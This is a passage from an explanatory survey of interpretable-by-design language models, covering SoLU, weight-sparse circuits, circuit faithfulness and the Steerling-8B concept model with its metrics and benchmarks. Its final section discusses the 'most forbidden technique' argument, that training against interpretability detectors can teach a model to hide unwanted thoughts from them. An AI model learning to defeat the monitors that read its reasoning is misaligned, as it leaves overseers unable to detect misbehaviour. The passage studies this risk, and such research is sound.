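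The interpretable neurons included one for numbers that count people, and separate ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so some of the improvement came from the normalisation.

### Features hidden by the normalisation

Layer normalisation weakens the case for SoLU because it can restore what SoLU has shrunk. Suppose a feature is spread over two of four neurons, and SoLU reduces it to (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0). Normalisation turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result as for a vector ten times larger. Later layers can then use the feature at full strength, although it looked weak in the activations people inspected.

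The same argument applies to the division inside the softmax. It scales every neuron by the same amount, and normalisation cancels any common scale, so a model that used x · eˣ would produce the same outputs. The division changes only the activations seen before normalisation.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of such hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Far more of the neuron's weak activations came from unrelated text after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blind, but its result is consistent with the mathematics. They still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that it might make some features easier to read by hiding others.

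The researchers later added that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. A neuron's strongest activations may share a theme even when its weaker ones do not, and SoLU enlarges strong activations relative to weak ones. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore good evidence that neurons' strongest activations more often share a theme, but poor evidence that each neuron has a single meaning.

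### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero. (This is not the Gao who led the survey of intrinsically interpretable models.) A zero weight transmits no signal for later steps to amplify, unlike a small activation.

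After each training step, their method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps two of four weights, and an update produces 0.90, −0.05, 0.06 and 0. The method keeps 0.90 and 0.06. At the next step it still computes updates for the two zero weights, so either can replace a kept weight if its update is large enough.

Training starts with a full set of weights, and the number allowed to be nonzero usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network. A table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone remains dense, so the sparse weights don't have to encode common token pairs.

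The limit on weights discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels of the residual stream. Ten neurons need ten weights to read a concept from one channel, but 500 if it is spread over 50 channels.

### Finding the circuit for one task

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string.

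They describe a network as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they attach an on-off switch to every node. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data, an operation called mean ablation. They then train the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

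task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how much an extra node costs. A switch has no useful gradient because its output jumps from 0 to 1, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. In most of the experiments, the circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with similar loss on the training data. At any given task loss, the circuits in the sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model. Reducing the number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller but worsened the model's predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and improved predictions.

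### How the network closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It has to remember which mark opened the string, often many tokens earlier.

The first feed-forward block processes the opening token with two neurons. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both kinds. The other distinguishes the kinds and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Their outputs go to separate channels of the residual stream.

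A later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the keys come from the quotation detector, the values come from the type neuron, and the query is a positive constant.

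Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark, and the keys at four other tokens are 0. The opening mark gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.97 or −0.97. A positive output raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative output raises the score of the closing single mark.

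The main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, including the 9 that the task needs. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that people might find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A channel detects opening brackets, one attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold between them separates flat lists from nested ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05. If this description is correct, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

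The model makes this mistake even without pruning, and so do dense models of similar ability. The researchers also fooled the model into closing a flat list twice by placing unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because the description predicted errors on inputs that nobody had used to find it. However, the circuit is harder to isolate because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

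### Whether a pruned circuit describes the whole model

Gao and colleagues found that freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. The circuit's nodes are therefore sufficient for the task after pruning and important to the full model. However, these tests do not establish that the nodes do the same thing in the pruned model as in the full one.

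*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) examined this gap with two-layer models trained on children's stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks. On a third task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then changed a pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

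Pruning can produce new behaviour because a removed node no longer cancels the effects of other nodes. If one node adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, the word gains nothing in the full model. Deleting the second node makes the word a strong prediction. Layer normalisation makes this worse by enlarging the small signal that remains after pruning. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its full-model scale, the circuits became much larger.

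Some nodes also changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another test, sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" always paired a male and a female name. A circuit could therefore predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used only the opposite-gender rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got those sentences right 81 per cent of the time, so it could not have been relying on that rule alone.

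Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones. The models were tiny, with 0.5 to 1.3 million non-zero weights. The results are evidence against this way of finding circuits, but provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself helps. A commenter on Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to remove, so that a circuit that depended on a convenient set of deletions would fail.

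### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether some single weights in the feed-forward blocks can be explained without choosing a task or pruning the model. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule might cover words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

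They then checked the rule on new text. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss by 0.009, and restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 0.001, the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule must score at least 75 per cent on both measures and apply to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
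|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but more than 90 per cent of the remaining weights in the sparse version still lacked one. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have a reliable rule, and about a quarter of them did in the sparse models. These rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it contributes.

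### Few connections or few active neurons

Sparse weights limit which parts of a network can ever affect each other, while sparse activations limit how many neurons are active on a particular input. A neuron with four incoming weights may still be active on every token, and a neuron active once in a thousand tokens may read from every channel. Leo Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights have the advantage of making it certain that few parts interact. With sparse activations alone, overlapping features can leave unwanted connections between unrelated parts.

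*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests a strict limit on activations. Its main model has five layers with 8,192 feed-forward neurons each. For every token, each layer keeps its 8 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so later normalisation cannot restore them.

They measured readability by having a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most. The model then used the description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated the neuron, which half of them did. Accuracy averaged 86.6 per cent over 100 neurons, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7 per cent for a dense model of the same width, and 50 per cent for guessing. Unlike the SoLU ratings, this test includes passages that should not activate the neuron, although the passages that do are still skewed towards strong activations.

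Explaining the model's predictions also took few neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons was enough to preserve 95 per cent of the probability of "eat". One of these neurons was for hunger. Reversing and amplifying it sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate". When the researchers removed all 11 neurons from the full model, about 20 per cent of the probability remained, so other neurons also supported the prediction. Across 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

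These counts aren't comparable with the 12 nodes in the quotation circuit. Each circuit here explains one prediction instead of a whole task, the counts include only feed-forward neurons, and each neuron has a full set of connections.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. They trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This supports superposition as a cause of mixed neurons, at least when a network has to compress features that are already separate.

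### Codebooks, word senses and small experts

Other label-free designs restrict what a model can combine. Codebook features replace each activation vector with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, so people can inspect a hidden state as a set of discrete codes. A Backpack model gives every word several sense vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Changing a sense vector has a predictable effect if the weights are fixed, but an ordinary transformer computes those weights, and how it does so stays hidden. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few small subnetworks called experts. Some designs use very many tiny experts, which could each specialise in one subject. However, most such models are designed to save computation, and Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which their active units still respond to several unrelated things.

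### Size, efficiency and links to existing models

Elhage and colleagues tested SoLU in a model with 50 billion parameters, where its benefit was smallest. Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability in weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in 2026. Korznikov and colleagues' main model has about 21 million weights in its feed-forward layers.

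Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply large, regular blocks of numbers quickly, but the non-zero weights in these models are scattered irregularly. On one common processor, the circuits that multiply regular blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the general-purpose circuits about 60 trillion. Training also computes updates for the weights that are zero. Better software could make these networks more efficient, but Gao and colleagues expect them never to match the efficiency of dense ones.

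They therefore tried to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, small networks that translate activations between the two models before every attention and feed-forward block. Training also pushed hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions.

To test the link, they gave both models code with a double quotation mark and changed the channel that represents the type of mark in the sparse model. When they translated this change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar intervention on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges can therefore help identify changes that control a dense model, but these two tests don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit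 as the sparse one.

Leo Gao considers having to train a new model a drawback of the method, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean. Training a new model may also be unnecessary for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description of the models' computation as sparse autoencoders do. This finding makes ordinary models easier to trace, but naming their parts remains a problem because the neurons in a sparse description can still have several meanings.

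## Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through named concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its last step builds each prediction from a library of 33,732 named concepts, about 101,000 unnamed ones and a residual. Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. They describe earlier designs with built-in concepts or prototypes as much smaller and limited to far fewer concepts. The weights came out in February 2026 with a short post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), and the full paper followed in June. Guide Labs built the model and offers it as a product, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from its makers.

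### Building the concept library

Madsen and colleagues found no existing concept library broad enough for general text, so they built one with an automated system called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each and had a language model attach short tags to every chunk, which produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The language model scored the groups for coherence, which eliminated about 17,000 of them, and gave each remaining group a name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts that describe content. The researchers added just over 100 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment.

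They then trained a smaller model, the annotator, to attach these labels to the whole training corpus of 11 billion chunks. Steerling learned from the annotator's labels, which are less accurate than the tags they derive from. A language model judge rated relevance from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning that the concept is moderately present in the chunk. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts built from them 3.50 and the annotator's labels 2.94. The same model had written the tags and named the groups, so it may have missed its own mistakes. However, people who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

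To check whether the concepts mean anything to people, the researchers showed nine annotators only the words most typical of each concept. They ranked words by lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "leash" makes up 1 in 1,000 words in chunks about missing pets and 1 in 50,000 words overall, its lift is 50. In a test of 100 concepts, the annotators judged the words to be recognisable as a concept in 55 per cent of responses, borderline in 27 per cent and incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of two kinds of related but wrong concept 2.72 and 2.08.

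The study is good evidence for the naming procedure, though it covers only a tiny part of the library. It compares the names with words in the labelled text and doesn't use Steerling's internal variables, so it can't show that those variables match the names.

### Splitting the hidden state in three

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the positions within a block in any order. For each position, its transformer layers produce a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every possible token, but Steerling first passes h through a concept module.

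One small network in the module gives each named concept an activation k_i between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding K_i, a learned vector of the same length as h. The module adds up the embeddings, weighted by the activations:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + k_nK_n

A second network does the same for the unknown concepts, which have no labels, and produces the sum û. The residual ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û, and the output matrix receives

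h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Multiplying by the output matrix is a linear operation, so every logit splits into the same three parts. Suppose the known concepts contribute 2.1 to the logit of the token "surgery", the unknown concepts contribute 0.9 and the residual contributes −0.4. The logit is

2.1 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 2.6

and the first two terms split further into contributions from single concepts. In the final version, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones take part at each position, so a person has at most 160 contributions to read.

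The split is exact because, as in PRISM, the residual makes up any difference. Random concept embeddings would give an equally exact split, so exactness alone proves little. The named concepts explain a prediction only if they account for most of it and each one's activation tracks what its name describes.

### How much of a prediction comes from concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the first of these with a score called concept contribution. It ignores the signs of the three terms and divides the two concept terms by the total. In the example it is

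(2.1 + 0.9) / (2.1 + 0.9 + 0.4) = 3.0/3.4 = 0.88

Steerling-8B's average score on held-out text is 0.876, which counts the contributions of both named and unknown concepts. In the example, the named concepts alone supply only 2.1/3.4, or 0.62, of the prediction. Researchers have to work out what an unknown concept means after training, as they would with a neuron in any other network.

Another weakness of the score is that it is computed from one token's logit at a time, while the choice between tokens depends on the differences between their logits. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", and the residual adds 0.5 to "cat" alone. The concept contribution for "cat" is 10/10.5, or about 0.95, but only the residual makes "cat" more likely than "dog".

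Removing the residual is a more direct test, but the two accounts of it differ. In the February post, Guide Labs reported that dropping the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In the paper, Madsen and colleagues describe a trial with models of about 1 billion parameters, which lost so much capability without a residual that the researchers kept it. These findings are compatible because multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that appears when a model has to predict ordinary text. Both tests kept the unknown concepts, so neither measured what the model can do with named concepts alone.

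The module's design suggests one reason the residual matters. To save memory, the module builds all the unknown embeddings from 256 basic vectors, so û can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. The known concepts can reach the other dimensions, but training also requires their activations to follow the labels, so much of what doesn't fit a label has to go into the residual.

Madsen and colleagues also claim that the module avoids superposition, because each concept has its own embedding. This removes the need to recover directions from a trained network, as sparse autoencoders try to do. But the embeddings still overlap, since 135,000 of them can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions. Moving the hidden state along one concept's direction will usually move it along others too.

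### Four losses and teacher forcing

Training combines four losses. The first is the usual error in predicting the masked tokens, which the model computes from h̄.

The concept loss ties the activations to the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and does not indicate which tokens express the concept. The loss therefore combines a concept's activations at the masked tokens of a chunk into a probability that it occurs at least once:

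1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where each number now refers to a token. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.93. The loss pushes this probability up if the chunk has the label and down if it doesn't. One high activation is enough, so nothing in this loss forces "missing pet" to respond to the word "dog" and not to a nearby comma. The loss also treats an unlabelled concept as absent, although the annotator may have missed it.

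The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply what the correct named concepts leave out. It is the squared distance between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the sum the module would compute from the true labels. If the known activations matched the labels and this loss reached zero, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones by penalising the covariance between k̂ and û. Like whitening, it detects only linear dependence. It also depends on the scale of the values, so halving every value of û cuts the loss to a quarter without changing how much information û carries about k̂.

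If the output matrix always received predicted activations, the first loss could push those activations to carry extra information about the next word, which is leakage. To reduce this risk, the module sometimes replaces k̂ with k̂* during training, a technique called teacher forcing. The probability of replacement falls from 1 to 0.5 during pretraining, the main stage, and reaches 0 in mid-training, the shorter stage that follows. The early phase resembles the independent training that Koh and colleagues used for concept bottlenecks. By the end, the output depends only on predicted activations, as it does in use, so the first loss can again encourage leakage. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability metrics, but none measures how much information a named activation carries beyond the concept it names.

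### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

The formal definition behind the model concerns a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces models that satisfy five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated tolerance, before anyone carries it out.
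3. Validity: training has prepared the model for the intervention.
4. Interpretation: the description that people see is accurate for the variable it describes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Suppose a concept has an activation of 0.6 and would add 2.0 to a logit at full activation. It contributes 1.2, and setting its activation to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.2. These two numbers would match even if the concept were called "sports" but also encoded a person's gender. Such leakage violates only the fourth condition, so meeting the first three can't establish that an explanation is true in the sense a reader cares about.

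The list is useful because it separates failures that people often conflate. But it is a loose standard, because the designer chooses both the tolerance and the share of each prediction that the concepts must supply. If the required share were 40 per cent, a model whose concepts supply half of each prediction would qualify.

Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, which fit the definition less well. Input attribution estimates which tokens in the prompt mattered. The mask helps here because Steerling was trained on inputs with masked tokens, whereas an ordinary language model was never trained on blanks. However, the method averages the model's sensitivity at points along a straight line between the mask's embedding and the token's, rather than simply replacing the token with the mask. Madsen and colleagues describe this line as a path of states on which the model trained, but training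 includes only its two ends.

The other kind of explanation retrieves passages from the training data. Guide Labs announced in February that the model could trace its output to the data that "drove" it, but the paper claims only that the retrieved passages are similar to the output. The search index contains embeddings from a different model, and a small network translates Steerling's hidden states into that model's space. A retrieved passage may therefore resemble the output without having influenced it.

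### Steering, and why it failed at first

Steering changes the output by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states. The method scales the concept's embedding K_c to length 1 and adds γ times the result at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen depth onwards. It sets γ for each concept so that the largest effect on any token's logit is the same across concepts. If one unit of a direction raises the most affected token's logit by 0.5 and the target increase is 4, γ is 8.

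To suppress a concept, the method subtracts the concept's direction and lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept makes more likely. It leaves all other tokens alone to avoid boosting unrelated ones. When the researchers simply subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their output vectors point away from the concept.

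Adding a direction in the earlier layers differs from changing one term in the final sum because the change passes through the remaining transformer layers. Their response can't be predicted from the exact split of the logit, so experiments are needed to determine whether steering works.

Madsen and colleagues tested it on a late pretraining checkpoint, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each generated text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either is low.

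| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model made the concept appear more strongly in the text than prompting did, but it made the text worse. It was also unreliable for less frequent concepts, roughly a third of which never activated at any steering strength. Pretraining had not included injected directions, so steering did not meet the researchers' own validity condition.

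Other problems had appeared late in pretraining. The share of masked tokens rose gradually towards 80 per cent, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. In the final third, the independence loss rose sharply, to about 2.7. By then the model had little visible text and relied more on its own concept predictions than on true labels. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the known and unknown concepts had come to carry overlapping information. They had seen no sign of this in their smaller trial runs.

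Mid-training used another 150 billion tokens to repair the damage. The researchers went back to masking rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and added more mathematics and code. They also tripled the rate at which training randomly drops the residual, and penalised covariance between the residual and the known concepts. During four short phases, they injected concept directions and added two losses. One rewards the model for activating the injected concept, and the other rewards it for favouring the words with the highest lift for that concept.

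The MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent, the independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, and steering improved on every measure. In a shorter experiment run with and without the steering phases, the phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed the benchmark scores. But the steered model scored 1.148, no better than the 1.156 that the pretrained model reached when the prompt described the concept, and the steered text was of much lower quality. The comparison between checkpoints did not repeat the prompting test, so it doesn't show whether steering the improved model works better than prompting it.

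The model learned to follow instructions in a last training stage, which had no steering phases. Concept contribution rose to 0.893, but the independence loss also rose to 2.863, above its pretraining peak. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may behave differently in conversations than in ordinary documents.

### What the metrics measure as models grow

Madsen and colleagues claim that their models become easier to interpret as they grow. They base this on concept contribution, the independence loss, the concept loss and a score called known concept alignment. To compute the alignment score, they multiply a concept's embedding by the output matrix to find the tokens it promotes most strongly. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens match the concept's name. Steerling-8B averages 3.77, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept but include many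 unrelated ones, and 4 means that most of them fit.

The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because the loss averages over all 33,732 labels and the annotator attached only about eight to a chunk in its own test. A detector that ignored the text and gave every label a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs also report an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts in held-out text, which is better evidence.

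For the scaling experiments, the researchers trained smaller next-token and diffusion models, with and without the concept module. At each of four compute budgets, they tried four to six model sizes, since a larger model can be trained on fewer tokens with the same compute. They then fitted curves to the results to forecast Steerling-8B's performance. The first forecast uses only compute, while the joint forecast uses the numbers of parameters and tokens separately. The measured values are from after mid-training.

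| Metric | Compute-only forecast | Joint forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of small model. This is the strongest part of the case, because the design doesn't guarantee it. The forecasts are less impressive. Madsen and colleagues point out that the independence loss was better than forecast, but that is true only of the compute-only curve. The joint curve fit the small diffusion models better, accounting for 94 per cent of the variation in this loss, compared with 75 per cent for the compute-only curve. The actual loss was more than twice the joint forecast. The instruction-tuned model missed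 both forecasts.

The concept and independence losses improve mainly with more parameters, while alignment improves mainly with more training tokens. No single split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens is best for all four metrics.

### Whether the cost stays fixed

In the paper's fitted curves, loss falls faster with compute for models with the concept module than for ordinary ones. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss of diffusion models by about 15 per cent with the module and 11 per cent without it. For next-token models, the reductions are about 15 and 13 per cent. But Madsen and colleagues wrote in a June 2026 summary that both kinds of model follow the same slope, with a small constant gap.

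If these trends continued, models with concepts would eventually overtake those without, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed size of the library. The concept module holds about 89 per cent of all parameters in their smallest model and about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models do badly for their compute because so much of it goes on the library. As models grow, the library's share shrinks and the loss falls faster than it otherwise would. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the small models can't be used to estimate the long-run slope.

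The forecast for Steerling-8B also supports a curve that levels off. Such a curve predicted a loss of 2.61, much closer to the actual 2.72 than the 2.25 predicted by extending the steep line. But the curve's fitted limit, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from about 0.14 to 2.47.

These experiments also used far less compute than Steerling-8B. The concept models used from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the ordinary ones used at most 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times the highest figure for the concept models. The clearest test of how much the concept module reduces performance would be a comparison with an ordinary model of Steerling's size trained on the same data, but the experiments don't include one. The results show no sign that the reduction grows within the range tested, but they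 don't establish that it stays fixed at 8 billion parameters or beyond.

### Benchmarks against other models

The researchers compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size without built-in concepts. The compute figures are approximate multiples of Steerling's training compute, and the scores are average percentages over seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute | Average score |
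|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling scores within about 10 per cent of the other models on average and beats those trained with comparable compute. The first claim is roughly right, since the six other models average 57.8. The second leaves out LLaDA, which also used about twice Steerling's compute and scored 10 points higher. LLaDA is the closest match in the table because it is also a masked diffusion model. Differences in training data could account for some or all of LLaDA's lead over Steerling, and of Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek.

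The instruction-tuned version compares less well with other models. On a different set of six benchmarks, Madsen and colleagues report an average of 33.6 for Steerling, 27.9 for LLaMA2 and 37.4 for DeepSeek. LLaDA, LLaMA3 and OLMo 2 all scored above 50. These results show that a model with a concept module can reach a useful level of ability with modest compute, but they can't rule out that the module lowers performance.

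### A comparison from another group

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026). They started from three premises about what a person with limited time needs from an interpretable model: each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the person; the concepts' values must fully determine the output; and the model must combine the concepts simply enough for the person to follow. They turned these premises into mathematical constraints and built language models that satisfy them. They report that these models match equivalent opaque ones without giving up any interpretability, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design.

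This supports the general claim that built-in concepts need not reduce performance, and it comes from researchers at other institutions. The two groups have some connection, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for comments on their manuscript and cite his theory as a forerunner of their recipe. The test involved other models, so it does not check any of the figures for Steerling-8B.

Of these three premises, Steerling falls short mainly on the second. Its named concepts do not fully determine the output, because the unknown concepts and the residual can change it while every named activation stays the same. It is also doubtful that Steerling meets the third. A list of 160 contributions for each token is short compared with the full library, but few people could follow it through a paragraph.

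### The part of the computation that the concepts cover

The concept module explains only the last step of a prediction. Suppose Steerling writes "surgery", and the list of contributions shows that a concept for medical treatment added 1.2 to that word's logit. This explains why "surgery" scored well once the concept was active, but not why the concept was active. The transformer layers computed that activation with neurons and attention heads, which have no assigned meanings.

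The gap matters most when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. The layers could activate the same medical concept whether they matched a memorised phrase in the question or inferred the concept from the symptoms, and the list of contributions would look similar in both cases. Input attribution might show that the phrase mattered, but not how the layers used it.

Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and describe inherent interpretability as "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". About 96 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters lie outside the concept module.

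## Whether training for interpretability can produce only its appearance

Madsen and colleagues judge Steerling-8B partly by quantities that they also trained it to improve. Critics object to designs that work this way. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When people train a network to do well on a measure, the measure becomes a worse check of the property it stands for.
2. Designs with built-in meaning train networks on measures of interpretability.
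3. The readings from these networks may therefore look right without being right.

### How training weakens a test

Suppose that in 40 of 100 networks, the unit labelled "airplane" does represent airplanes. A test passes 36 of those 40 and wrongly passes 6 of the other 60. Discarding every network that fails leaves 42, of which 36, or 86 per cent, are good. This more than doubles the share of good networks, but repeating the test can't separate the 36 from the 6, because all of them pass.

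Training on a measure can therefore improve the property being measured while making the measure useless as a check. Gradient descent may do worse than simply selecting networks from a fixed pool, because it pushes a network towards passing, and passing may be easier without the property than with it.

### Where the phrase "most forbidden technique" comes from

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly removes such thoughts and partly makes the remaining ones harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

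Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the argument into a rule in 2025. If an AI produces an output X by some method M, and people examine M with a technique T, the rule is to train only on X. He called training on T "the most forbidden technique", because people need T to detect misbehavior and such training teaches the model to defeat it. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes both arguments and accepts them for language models. It allows one exception, for a tool thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, but Byrnes considers this unlikely to work.

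A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about Guide Labs' announcement of Steerling-8B called the model's design an obvious example of the technique. The poster understood Steerling-8B to be a diffusion language model with a sparse autoencoder before its output matrix and a loss that aligns the autoencoder's activations with labelled concepts. The poster warned that the model could appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

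### Structural constraints, label losses and detector penalties

The objection's second premise covers three practices that guarantee different things.

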